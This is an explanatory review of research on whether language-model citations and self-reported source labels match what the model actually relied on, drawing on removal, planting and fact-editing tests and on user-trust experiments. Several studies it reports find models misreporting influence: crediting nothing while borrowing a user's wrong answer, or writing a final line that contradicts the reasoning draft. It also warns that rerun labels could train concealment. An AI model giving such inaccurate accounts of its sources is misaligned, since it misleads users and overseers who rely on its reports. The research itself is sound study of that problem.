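Suppose the context contains Source A's sentence about the closure, Source B's sentence about the ferry, and a third sentence, "Tickets cost £4." The response is "The ferry ran on 5 March." The probabilities below are invented. The ticket sentence doesn't affect them, so four rows cover all eight subsets of the three sentences.

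| Sentences kept, with or without the ticket price | Probability of the response | Logit | Probability predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 10% | −2.20 | 5% |
| A only | 20% | −1.39 | 35% |
| B only | 30% | −0.85 | 47% |
| A and B | 95% | 2.94 | 90% |

If we fit the formula to all eight subsets without the penalty, each weight is the average logit with the source minus the average without it. For Source A, this is 0.78 − (−1.52) = 2.30. Source B scores 2.84, and the ticket price scores 0. The scores identify the two premises, but the formula's predictions are only approximate because the conclusion needs both premises together, and a linear formula can only add their separate effects.

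A long document has too many subsets to test them all, but the number of runs needed depends mainly on how many sentences matter and grows only slowly with the total number of sentences. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models on question answering and summarization. Removing the sentences ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the response at least as much as removing those chosen by simpler methods, such as similarity to the response.

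ContextCite can also find a passage that the model misread. A search for support would find nothing, since no passage supports the mistaken statement. The main drawback is that 32 runs take about 32 times as much compute as writing the response, although they can happen in parallel and the same runs serve every sentence in the answer.

### Cheaper tests and better citations

Later methods reduce the cost of each new answer or use removal to train a model to cite.

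| Method | What it does | Extra cost for a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Removes random subsets | 32 runs or more |
| SelfCite | Trains a model to choose citations that pass removal tests | None after training |
| AT2 | Predicts the effect of removal from the model's attention | Less than half a run |
| BLIP | Finds a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer | About the cost of the original question |

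Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if the response becomes less likely without the cited text and stays likely with the cited text alone. The two parts combine into one formula:

reward = log *p*(response | cited text only) − log *p*(response | everything except the cited text)

In the ferry example, citing both premises scores log 0.95 − log 0.10 = 2.25, while citing only Source B scores log 0.30 − log 0.20 = 0.41. Adding the ticket price to the two premises still scores 2.25, so the formula doesn't discourage unnecessary citations. Chuang and colleagues had to correct for this by balancing the length of citations in training. When they trained a model without this correction, its citations grew much longer, and citation F1 on one set of questions was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

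With the correction, training raised average F1 over five sets of tasks from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of several candidate citations for each statement raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. These scores come from GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supports the statement, so they show that SelfCite finds better support, but not that its citations more accurately reflect which passages the model used.

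Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which does most of its computation in advance. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that use information from earlier words when the model generates the next one. AT2 uses about 64,000 runs to learn which heads' attention predicts the effect of removing text. It then scores the sources for a new answer about as accurately as methods that remove text many times, but it needs access to the model's internals. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to leave out one source at a time, for example by using a smaller model to narrow down the sources, but loses some accuracy.

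Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) reverse the test in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. Their system, BLIP, searches for a set of sentences that is enough to reproduce the model's answer, but no longer is if any one sentence is removed. It works with any model because it compares answers and doesn't need probabilities. One intended use is helping journalists check names a model extracts from long police records. Asking the model to name its own evidence is less reliable, since the sentences GPT-4o chose reproduced its answer only about 74% of the time.

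### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding text instead of removing it. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens, appended it to a different passage, and ran the model again. Having "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage is no reason to cite that passage for a fact about penguins.

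The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful uses the second figure, which is a share of the tests in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, not of ordinary citations. The model might also have cited some of these passages without the added words.

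Khan and Bhuyan added the missing control, the same context without the planted words. They subtracted the control rate from the planted rate to isolate the effect of the planting. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted whichever four consecutive words of the claim had the most characters. The ranges below cover their four question sets.

| Where the words went | What counted | Planted | Control | Difference in points |
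|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage, not cited | A citation for the same claim | 3–15% | 0% | +3 to +15 |
| Passage from another question | A citation for the same claim | 2–11% | 0–1% | +2 to +11 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | 79–90% | 100% | −21 to −10 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | A citation for the same claim | 11–20% | About 0% | +11 to +20 |

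The third row shows why the control matters. The model had already cited every passage in that row before the planting, so the 79–90% rate isn't evidence that post-rationalization is extremely common. Counting only citations for the same claim gives a far lower rate. In the first row, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the original answer didn't cite that passage for the claim.

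Khan and Bhuyan say about one in seven citations was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. This fits two of the three sets, with rates of 14.0% and 14.8%, but the rate in the third was 9.1%. The pooled rate is 12.9%, or about one in eight.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the baseline, and one was three points worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The rewards never depended on which passage the agent cited, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. But the agents were trained to run their own searches and here received five fixed passages, so the result may not hold when they search for themselves.

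A redirected citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the planted passage may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted passage contains the claim's words. They didn't check the flagged cases by hand.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

*Cited but Unused* tests more directly where the answer came from. It replaces a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asks the question again. A model that gives the false value relied on the passages, while one that repeats the original value relied on memory.

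In six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of the claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. An automatic entailment check did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

This experiment also needed a correction because its first version changed the text of passages but not their titles. A model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the measured rates.

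The edited passages provide known cases for testing removal methods. Methods were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspect than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is pure guessing. Leaving out one source at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested, though that test included only 35 claims from memory. Removal probably scores low because it takes away evidence without supporting any other answer, so the model can fall back on another passage or on memory, whereas a false date in a passage forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

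### When removal gives the wrong answer

Redundant sources make each other's effect harder to detect. Suppose two documents both give the bridge's closure dates, and Source B is always present. Removing only one of the documents changes nothing, so a test that removes one source at a time would score both documents at zero. ContextCite sometimes removes both, so it can detect their effect, but with the probabilities above it would give each copy 1.90 instead of the 3.79 a single copy would get. With five copies, each would get only 0.24. This is a serious problem for web search, where many pages repeat the same fact.

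Removal can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Editing a fact can make the source implausible. In *Cited but Unused*, one model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when a date was moved by 2–5 years, and 16.3% of the time when it was moved by 120–200 years. The largest model's answers often gave the false date but included an objection that the source looked wrong. Some of the measured reliance on memory may therefore be a reasonable response to an implausible document.

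A different problem arises when a conclusion follows from earlier sentences in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite keeps the first sentence in the answer while it tests the second, so removing the source for the birth year may have no effect on the age. Labeled answers are especially prone to this problem because they often quote the premises before stating the conclusion. A test of the ferry inference would have to remove both quotations from the answer as well as from the documents.

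A source can also reinforce an answer that the model would have given anyway. If Source B raises the probability of "yes" from 90% to 99%, the logit rises by 2.4, about as much as Source A's score in the earlier example, but the answer stays the same with or without the source. A model that can answer without the documents may still rely on them when it has them. In *Cited but Unused*, one model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

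### Checking labels by removal

These tests could help check whether a provenance label describes how the model produced a sentence, but none of the experiments used them for this.

| Label | Test | Evidence against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased from Source A | Change "9 March" to "11 March" wherever the documents give the date | The model still writes "9 March" |
| Inferred from Sources A and B | Remove each source, then both, along with any quotations from them in the answer | The conclusion stays about as likely |
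| Model knowledge | Remove all the documents | The sentence becomes much less likely |

A failed test is more informative about a label than a pass. If the remark about the ferry's forty passengers remains likely without the documents, the model may have remembered it or made it up. If some document also gives the ferry's size, the model may have read it there. A failed test can also mislead, because if the tester overlooks a duplicate, a genuine paraphrase will look like memory.

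Tests that remove sources are better suited to auditing a system than to judging individual sentences. The best detectors in *Cited but Unused* compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the documents, and reached an average AUROC of 0.79. But claims from memory were rare, so more than half of the citations these detectors flagged were sound. The detectors also need probabilities that aren't available for the leading commercial models, and we can't tell whether the error rates of small open models apply to the commercial ones.

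Removing a source can't distinguish a paraphrase from an inference. "The bridge was shut from 3 to 9 March" and "The bridge reopened on 10 March" can both depend entirely on Source A, and both would become less likely without it. Counting the influential sources doesn't solve this, and neither did counting source sentences. To tell a paraphrase from an inference, a person or an entailment program has to compare the sentence with the source and judge whether it adds anything. In a long document, removal can narrow that comparison to a few sentences.

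## What models say they relied on, and whether it is true

Removal tests take extra runs and usually need someone outside the system to run them. It would be simpler for the model to state what its answer depended on. A "model knowledge" label is such a statement, but a reader who sees only one answer can't check it. Several studies from 2026 compare these statements with what happens when researchers remove or tamper with the information.

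### Checking a model's account against reruns

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions, each with a suggested answer, usually presented as a remark by an unsure user. They told the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone. To find out whether the suggestion mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it.

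| Answer with the suggestion present | Reruns that give the suggested answer anyway | Verdict on the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested answer | 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| The suggested answer | 2 of 4 | Not scored |
| The suggested answer | 3 or 4 of 4 | Not influential |
| Any other answer | Any number | Not influential |

Under this definition, a suggestion counts as not influential if it only makes a model more confident in the answer it would have given anyway, or if it pushes the model toward some third answer. Four reruns are few, but when the researchers simulated new sets of reruns, 97–98% of the verdicts stayed the same.

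A model can make two kinds of error. An *omission* leaves out a suggestion that was influential, while a *false attribution* credits one that was not. *Balanced accuracy* gives the two equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited) / 2

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or guesses at random. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most suggestions change nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10% of influential suggestions, yet its "none" answers were right more than 95% of the time because only 126 of about 3,400 suggestions were influential.

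### Eleven commercial models

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. About half the questions were trivia, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, a question set designed to elicit false answers. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
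|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited a suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it influenced their answer. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, credited influential suggestions more often, but also credited many that made no difference. The models rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in their answers. Some mentioned the suggestion, for example as "Norway (which you mentioned)", without indicating that the answer depended on it.

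The models did not often have anything to disclose, because wrong suggestions influenced them on only 0.6–5.9% of the trivia questions and 3.1–11.8% of the TruthfulQA questions, depending on the model. Influence was far greater in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which gave multiple-choice questions to 27 older models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. When a model knew the right answer and a user asserted a wrong one, the model kept the right answer 41% of the time on average. When the wrong answer came from a document, this fell to 31%. Most of the models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to object. But documents' greater influence is still a concern for document-based systems, and the main test by Zhou and colleagues used only users' suggestions.

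### Training on labels from reruns

Zhou and colleagues then used the reruns to train models, in a method they call CREDIT. A model answers many questions with supplied information, and reruns establish whether each piece influenced the answer. A program rewrites only the last line of each answer to match the result, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The model then trains on the corrected examples.

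The table compares this method with alternatives for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 105 trivia questions that the training didn't include.

| Treatment of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy of the final line |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| An instruction to name only information that changed the answer | 0.51 |
| Training to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 |
| The CREDIT training with the labels shuffled | 0.50 |
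| CREDIT | 0.86 |

Developers often train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may never see that reasoning. The model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there, but surprisingly, the acknowledgment didn't carry over to its answer. Monitoring a model's reasoning and informing its users may therefore require separate training. The shuffled labels show that learning to write the line in the right format wasn't enough either.

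Scores for three other open models rose from 0.60–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the CREDIT models scored about 0.8, still above every commercial model. But the commercial models had only the instruction, so this doesn't show how well they would do with the same training.

A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it can score almost as well. This rule scored 0.76–0.89 overall, mainly because a model that gives a wrong suggested answer has nearly always taken it from the user. But users can already see whether the answer matches their suggestion, so the rule gives them no new information. When the suggestion was correct, and the model might have known the answer anyway, the rule scored only 0.53–0.58 on the two Qwen3 models, while CREDIT scored 0.72–0.83.

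We can estimate how informative the trained model's line is from the counts for Qwen3-8B on the larger set. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, about 47% depended on it. That share was about 75% when the model credited the suggestion and about 26% when it wrote "none". So a reader who takes "none" as independent confirmation of their own idea would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

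Two people examined 100 of the trained model's errors. In 32 of 50 omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For example, when a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, the model answered "J.R. Ewing" and wrote "none". Without the suggestion, it correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. A "model knowledge" label here would have made the user's mistake look independently confirmed. In most of the false attributions, the model credited a suggestion for an answer it would have given anyway. Told that Monopoly has 32 houses, it agreed and claimed that it would not have given this answer otherwise, but it gave the same number in all four reruns without the suggestion.

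Even after training, the model's statement is less reliable than a removal test. A single rerun without the suggestion recovered the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this estimate is somewhat high because the rerun was one of the four used to determine the verdict. However, the trained model's statement comes with the answer and takes almost no extra computation.

### Which kinds of information the training covers

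CREDIT used four kinds of information in training: users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. The researchers also tested three kinds left out of training. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

| Where the suggested answer came from | Untrained | Trained on users' suggestions only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
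| A tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| A tag attached to the question (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| A user who claims expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| A note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting when tool outputs had influenced it. In 63 of 75 validation cases where a tool output did influence it, the model wrote "none". A developer who tested such a model only on users' suggestions would see a large improvement and miss this decline.

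Training on all four kinds carried over to tags and claims of expertise, but the gains fell to 0.04 and 0.08 when the wording was different. It barely helped with notes in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which users normally can't see. The trained model failed to mention 72% of these notes that influenced its answers. This matters because a business could put its preferred answers in the system prompt.

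The test closest to ordinary document use took passages from an existing benchmark, each written to argue for a wrong answer to a science question. The untrained model credited the passage in 98% of cases where it influenced the answer and in 65% where it did not. After training, these rates were 86–92% and 21–38% across three separate runs, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. When two pieces of information in one prompt pointed to different answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.75, and when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen3 models credited it just 8–9% of the time.

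In all these tests, a single piece of information states or argues for the answer, but in the ferry case each of the two sources supplies only a premise. CREDIT therefore provides evidence about the "model knowledge" label but does not show whether a model can correctly report that it inferred a conclusion from two sources.

### How a model produces a source report

CREDIT compares a model's statement with its behavior. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how a model produces such a statement. They gave each of four open models a one-sentence document and a question and, after it answered, asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

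Their method uses the model's *cache*, the numbers it stores for each token and uses when processing later tokens. The numbers stored for a question depend on the document that came before it. The researchers could therefore alter these numbers after the model had answered, without changing the text of the question or answer, and then ask the model about the source. They compared three hypotheses.

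| How the model might produce its report | Test | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|
| It looks at the document again | Remove or replace the document after the answer | 0% |
| It judges whether the answer fits what it knows | Keep the answer, but swap in the cache from a run with another document | 100% |
| It reads a trace left in the cache while it was answering | The same swap | 100%, always to match the other run |

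For example, a model reads "The capital of France is Paris", answers "Paris" and reports that it used the document. In another run, the same model reads "Snow melted slowly on the hills", also answers "Paris" and reports that it used its own knowledge. The researchers copied the second run's stored question and answer into the first. The model then reported that it had used its own knowledge, even though the document about Paris was still there. If the report depended only on whether "Paris" fits the model's knowledge, it would not have changed, because the answer and the knowledge were the same in both runs.

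The results support the third hypothesis, at least for these simple questions. Neither of the first two fully explains the results, though rereading or background knowledge might still contribute to the trace. In one test on the larger OLMo model, swapping the cached question alone changed only 6.7% of reports, so the trace seems to be spread across the question and the answer.

Afendulev and colleagues also found that pushing the cached numbers in a particular direction could reverse the report. In the two smaller models, a strong enough push reversed 98.9–100% of reports, while random pushes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Pushing in this direction while the model was answering switched 51–85% of answers between the document's value and the remembered one, against the prompt's instructions. The state behind the report therefore has some connection with how the model chooses a source.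 In one of the four tests, random pushes also switched 24% of answers, so the effect there is less specific to this direction.

None of this shows that source reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the answer and report they expected, so that any change would come from their intervention. Their expected reports also conflict with the definition that Zhou and colleagues use. All these models could name Paris as the capital of France without the document, so CREDIT would require "none", but Afendulev and colleagues expected the model to name the document. They acknowledge that the trace may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. Anyone writing a labeling policy would have to resolve the same ambiguity, since a sentence can be both in the document and in the model's memory.

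### Telling its own words from supplied ones

Labeling also requires the model to track which statements it wrote and which someone else supplied. Psychologists call the human version of this ability *reality monitoring*, which means telling what one perceived from what one imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models with at least 12 billion parameters a test adapted from one for people. Each model either received a pair of words or received one word and supplied the second. It then had to identify whether the second word was its own.

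When asked immediately, every model recognized its own words 100% of the time. Accuracy on supplied words was lower and varied, falling to 48% for one model, so some of the perfect scores may reflect a tendency to answer "mine". When the test followed a whole block of word pairs, accuracy was 47.6% for the models' own words and 66.4% for supplied ones. It was higher for supplied words mainly because the models now tended to call everything supplied. Without feedback, most models could barely tell the two apart, with the clear exception of Llama 3.3 70B.

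Correcting the models after each answer did not reliably help. It improved Llama 3.3's judgments but made its confidence less predictive of whether they were right. One Gemma model began to reverse its answers, labeling words it had written as supplied and supplied words as its own. Over the delayed tests as a whole, a model's stated confidence didn't predict whether it was correct.

These results apply to isolated word pairs and older open models. Ranjan and colleagues also kept the software's default limit on conversation length, and if the longer conversations exceeded it, the earliest words would have been missing from the models' input. The task also differs from provenance labeling, since a word the model generated a few turns earlier isn't a fact it learned in training. But an assistant in a long conversation has a similar problem when it must decide whether a claim came from the user's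 documents or its own earlier guess. If it wrongly attributes the guess to the documents, it could label the guess "paraphrased" when repeating it.

### Detecting reliance on memory from outside

If a model's own account is unreliable, a separate detector could assign the "model knowledge" label. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal state with and without a document in the prompt. Their detector used the difference to predict whether the document was likely to have been in the training data. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.71–0.95 across nine open models, compared with 0.55–0.60 for methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the text.

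A model that saw a document in training may still answer from the copy in its prompt, so the detector doesn't identify the source of any particular answer. In the main test, the familiar passages came from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February 2018, so the detector may partly be detecting a passage's age. On another Wikipedia dataset, it did no better than chance (0.48–0.55). The paper attributes this failure to the familiar and unfamiliar texts coming from different kinds of collection. But its book dataset had the same kind of mismatch, and the detector scored 0.84–0.97 on it.

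In the altered-fact experiment from *Cited but Unused*, having already learned a fact made Qwen2.5-7B more than four times as likely to answer from memory, though it still usually followed the passage. The best type of detector mostly measured whether the model had learned the fact. Its AUROC was 0.78 over all claims from this model but 0.65 among facts the model had already learned, where a reader would most need the detector.

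The paper also calculates when flagging suspect citations is worthwhile. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as flagging a sound citation, flags help on balance only if:

share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a false flag is as bad as a miss, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct, and the best of the six models reached 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Under that weighting, flagging reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for the largest model, but by 7% or less for the others. A "model knowledge" label assigned this way would therefore do more harm than good in many systems, unless readers lose little by checking a few sound citations.

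Qwen2.5-14B's objections to altered passages come close to what a labeling policy requires, because in about a quarter of cases the model gave both the passage's value and the one it had learned in training. But it did so only when the two conflicted, which doesn't help in the more common case where they agree.

### What an honest label would require

People usually call a statement honest if the speaker believes it. None of these studies measures what a model believes about its sources, so a false label could have several causes, which need different remedies.

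The model may lack the necessary self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly names lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but claims not to know when the same question begins with "Do you know the answer?" In the CREDIT study, the trained model made more errors when its own answer was unstable. It omitted 46% of influential information when one of the four reruns gave the suggested answer anyway, and 29% when none did.

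Good labels don't prove self-knowledge either. A separate program that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict whether the suggestion influenced the model with an AUROC of 0.78, presumably because some questions are harder than others. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement contains information that the question and suggested answer don't. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model observes its own processing.

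Habit is another possible cause, and it best explains why a model can accurately report relying on one kind of information but not another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 92% of the answer keys in its system prompt that influenced it and none of those that didn't, so it could evidently report its reliance correctly in some settings. Yet it credited only 8% of influential suggestions from users. GPT-5 credited 16% of influential suggestions but none of the eight influential answer keys. The key was labeled "for grading only", which may have discouraged GPT-5 from mentioning it.

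Training incentives can also produce false labels. Zhou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for every correct final line. About 79% of the practice answers didn't depend on the suggestion, so a model that always wrote "none" would already earn most of the reward. After training, the model still credited influential suggestions only 2–5% of the time. It could also earn the reward by ignoring the suggestion, which made "none" true. The trial left out parts of the method it was based on, including a balance between answers that depended on the suggestion and answers that didn't. It therefore shows how a badly designed reward can fail, but not that reinforcement learning must fail. It also doesn't explain why the commercial models behave as they do, since their training isn't public.

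Even a direct contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer is weak evidence that the model intended to mislead. Asked who Ramon Mercader assassinated, the trained Qwen3-8B took the wrong answer, Fidel Castro, from a tag attached to the question. Its reasoning drafted a line crediting the tag, but its final line was "none". After CREDIT training, such contradictions rose from 2% to 26% of the answers that had a draft, probably because the training corrected only the final line and left the drafts as they were. In the Monopoly example, the draft was right and the final line was wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn, however, that the same rerun labels could train a model to conceal influence, and a user who sees one answer couldn't tell that model from one that had answered from its own knowledge.

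## Experiments on citations, trust and checking

Users can check a model's statement by opening the source it cites, which is easier than rerunning the model to find out what influenced it. A provenance label also gives users a way to check a statement, so experiments on citations offer some evidence of how people might respond to a label such as "quoted".

### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations with every answer. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it.

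Some participants received relevant citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others received random citations taken from earlier participants' questions. GPT-4 had therefore not used even the relevant pages as sources. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

| Citations per answer | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
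| 0 | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 959 |
| 5 | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust about as much as five did. In a regression that controlled for demographics, having citations added 0.39 points to trust. Random citations subtracted 0.27, so their net gain was 0.13. These effects are small, since 0.39 points is about a sixth of a standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that citations in general raised trust. Their regression doesn't directly compare random citations with none. Its coefficients are also hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. About 44% of the people who saw citations got random ones, so the coefficients imply an average gain in trust of 0.28, while the averages give 0.41. The published code also treats each person's ten ratings as independent,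 which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), provides better evidence. Li and Aral showed Google's AI-written search summaries to a representative sample of US adults, with 4,927 participants across all conditions. The nine searches covered topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. References increased people's trust in the summaries and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or made up. Li and Aral attribute this to a "veneer of rigor". However, references significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics.

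### Why checking went with lower trust

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed only the page's address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Of the people shown one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those shown five. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to cross five citation numbers than one.

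People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Seeing an irrelevant address might have lowered their trust, but they might also have checked because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, which fits a philosophical account of trust as "anti-monitoring": the more people trust something, the less closely they monitor it. The researchers assigned citations at random but let participants decide whether to check, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

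Doubt alone could produce a large gap between the ratings of checked and unchecked answers. Suppose people doubt 20% of answers and rate those 6 and the rest 8.5. If they check half of the doubtful answers and none of the others, the checked answers average 6 and the unchecked ones 8.2, even if checking never changes a rating.

Answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. This could mean that checking removed the undeserved trust, or that people checked the answers they found least convincing. Seeing an irrelevant address didn't lower participants' ratings of later answers, so they don't seem to have concluded that the chatbot's citations were generally unreliable.

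The link between checking and distrust doesn't always hold. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI summaries clicked more often but spent less time on the results. People may click because they are interested, so a click is not a reliable sign of doubt. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to open a source before rating the answer.

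### Sources and reliance on wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted an answer as well as how they rated it. In this preregistered experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta. They didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

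The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three links to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
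| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. This improved calibration, but participants still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

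If people kept relying on answers at these rates, adding an explanation to the sources would increase the number of correct final answers when the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a less accurate model, it would reduce that number.

Participants opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24.2% if they hadn't, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. So even people who opened a relevant page usually kept the wrong answer. Those who didn't click were still right more often than those who saw no sources, which suggests that sources may also help in other ways, for example by making people think longer.

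Those who clicked also rated Theta's justification lower, as in the Ding experiment. Kim and colleagues leave open whether low ratings led to the clicks or the clicks lowered the ratings. The gap was 0.79 points on a 7-point scale for wrong answers and 0.25 for right ones, so part of the gap may reflect what people found on the pages. But the wrong answers they chose to check may have looked weaker from the start.

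People could catch some errors from the explanation alone. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result is further evidence for showing the premises next to an inference.

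### Why the two experiments differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. In the Kim experiment, sources also raised people's ratings of wrong answers. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised the average rating of a wrong answer's justification from 2.81 to 3.90, and people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet people agreed with the wrong answers less often when Theta gave sources. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, their results would have looked much more like Ding's.

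The Ding experiment couldn't show whether citations increased reliance on wrong answers, because the researchers didn't record which answers were wrong. If most answers were right, some of the extra trust in answers with relevant citations may have been justified.

The tasks also differed. Kim's participants had to answer a difficult question, which gave them a reason to use the links. Ding's participants asked whatever they liked and only had to rate the reply, and some may already have known the answer. Payment is a less likely explanation, since both groups seem to have been paid a flat fee rather than rewarded for being right.

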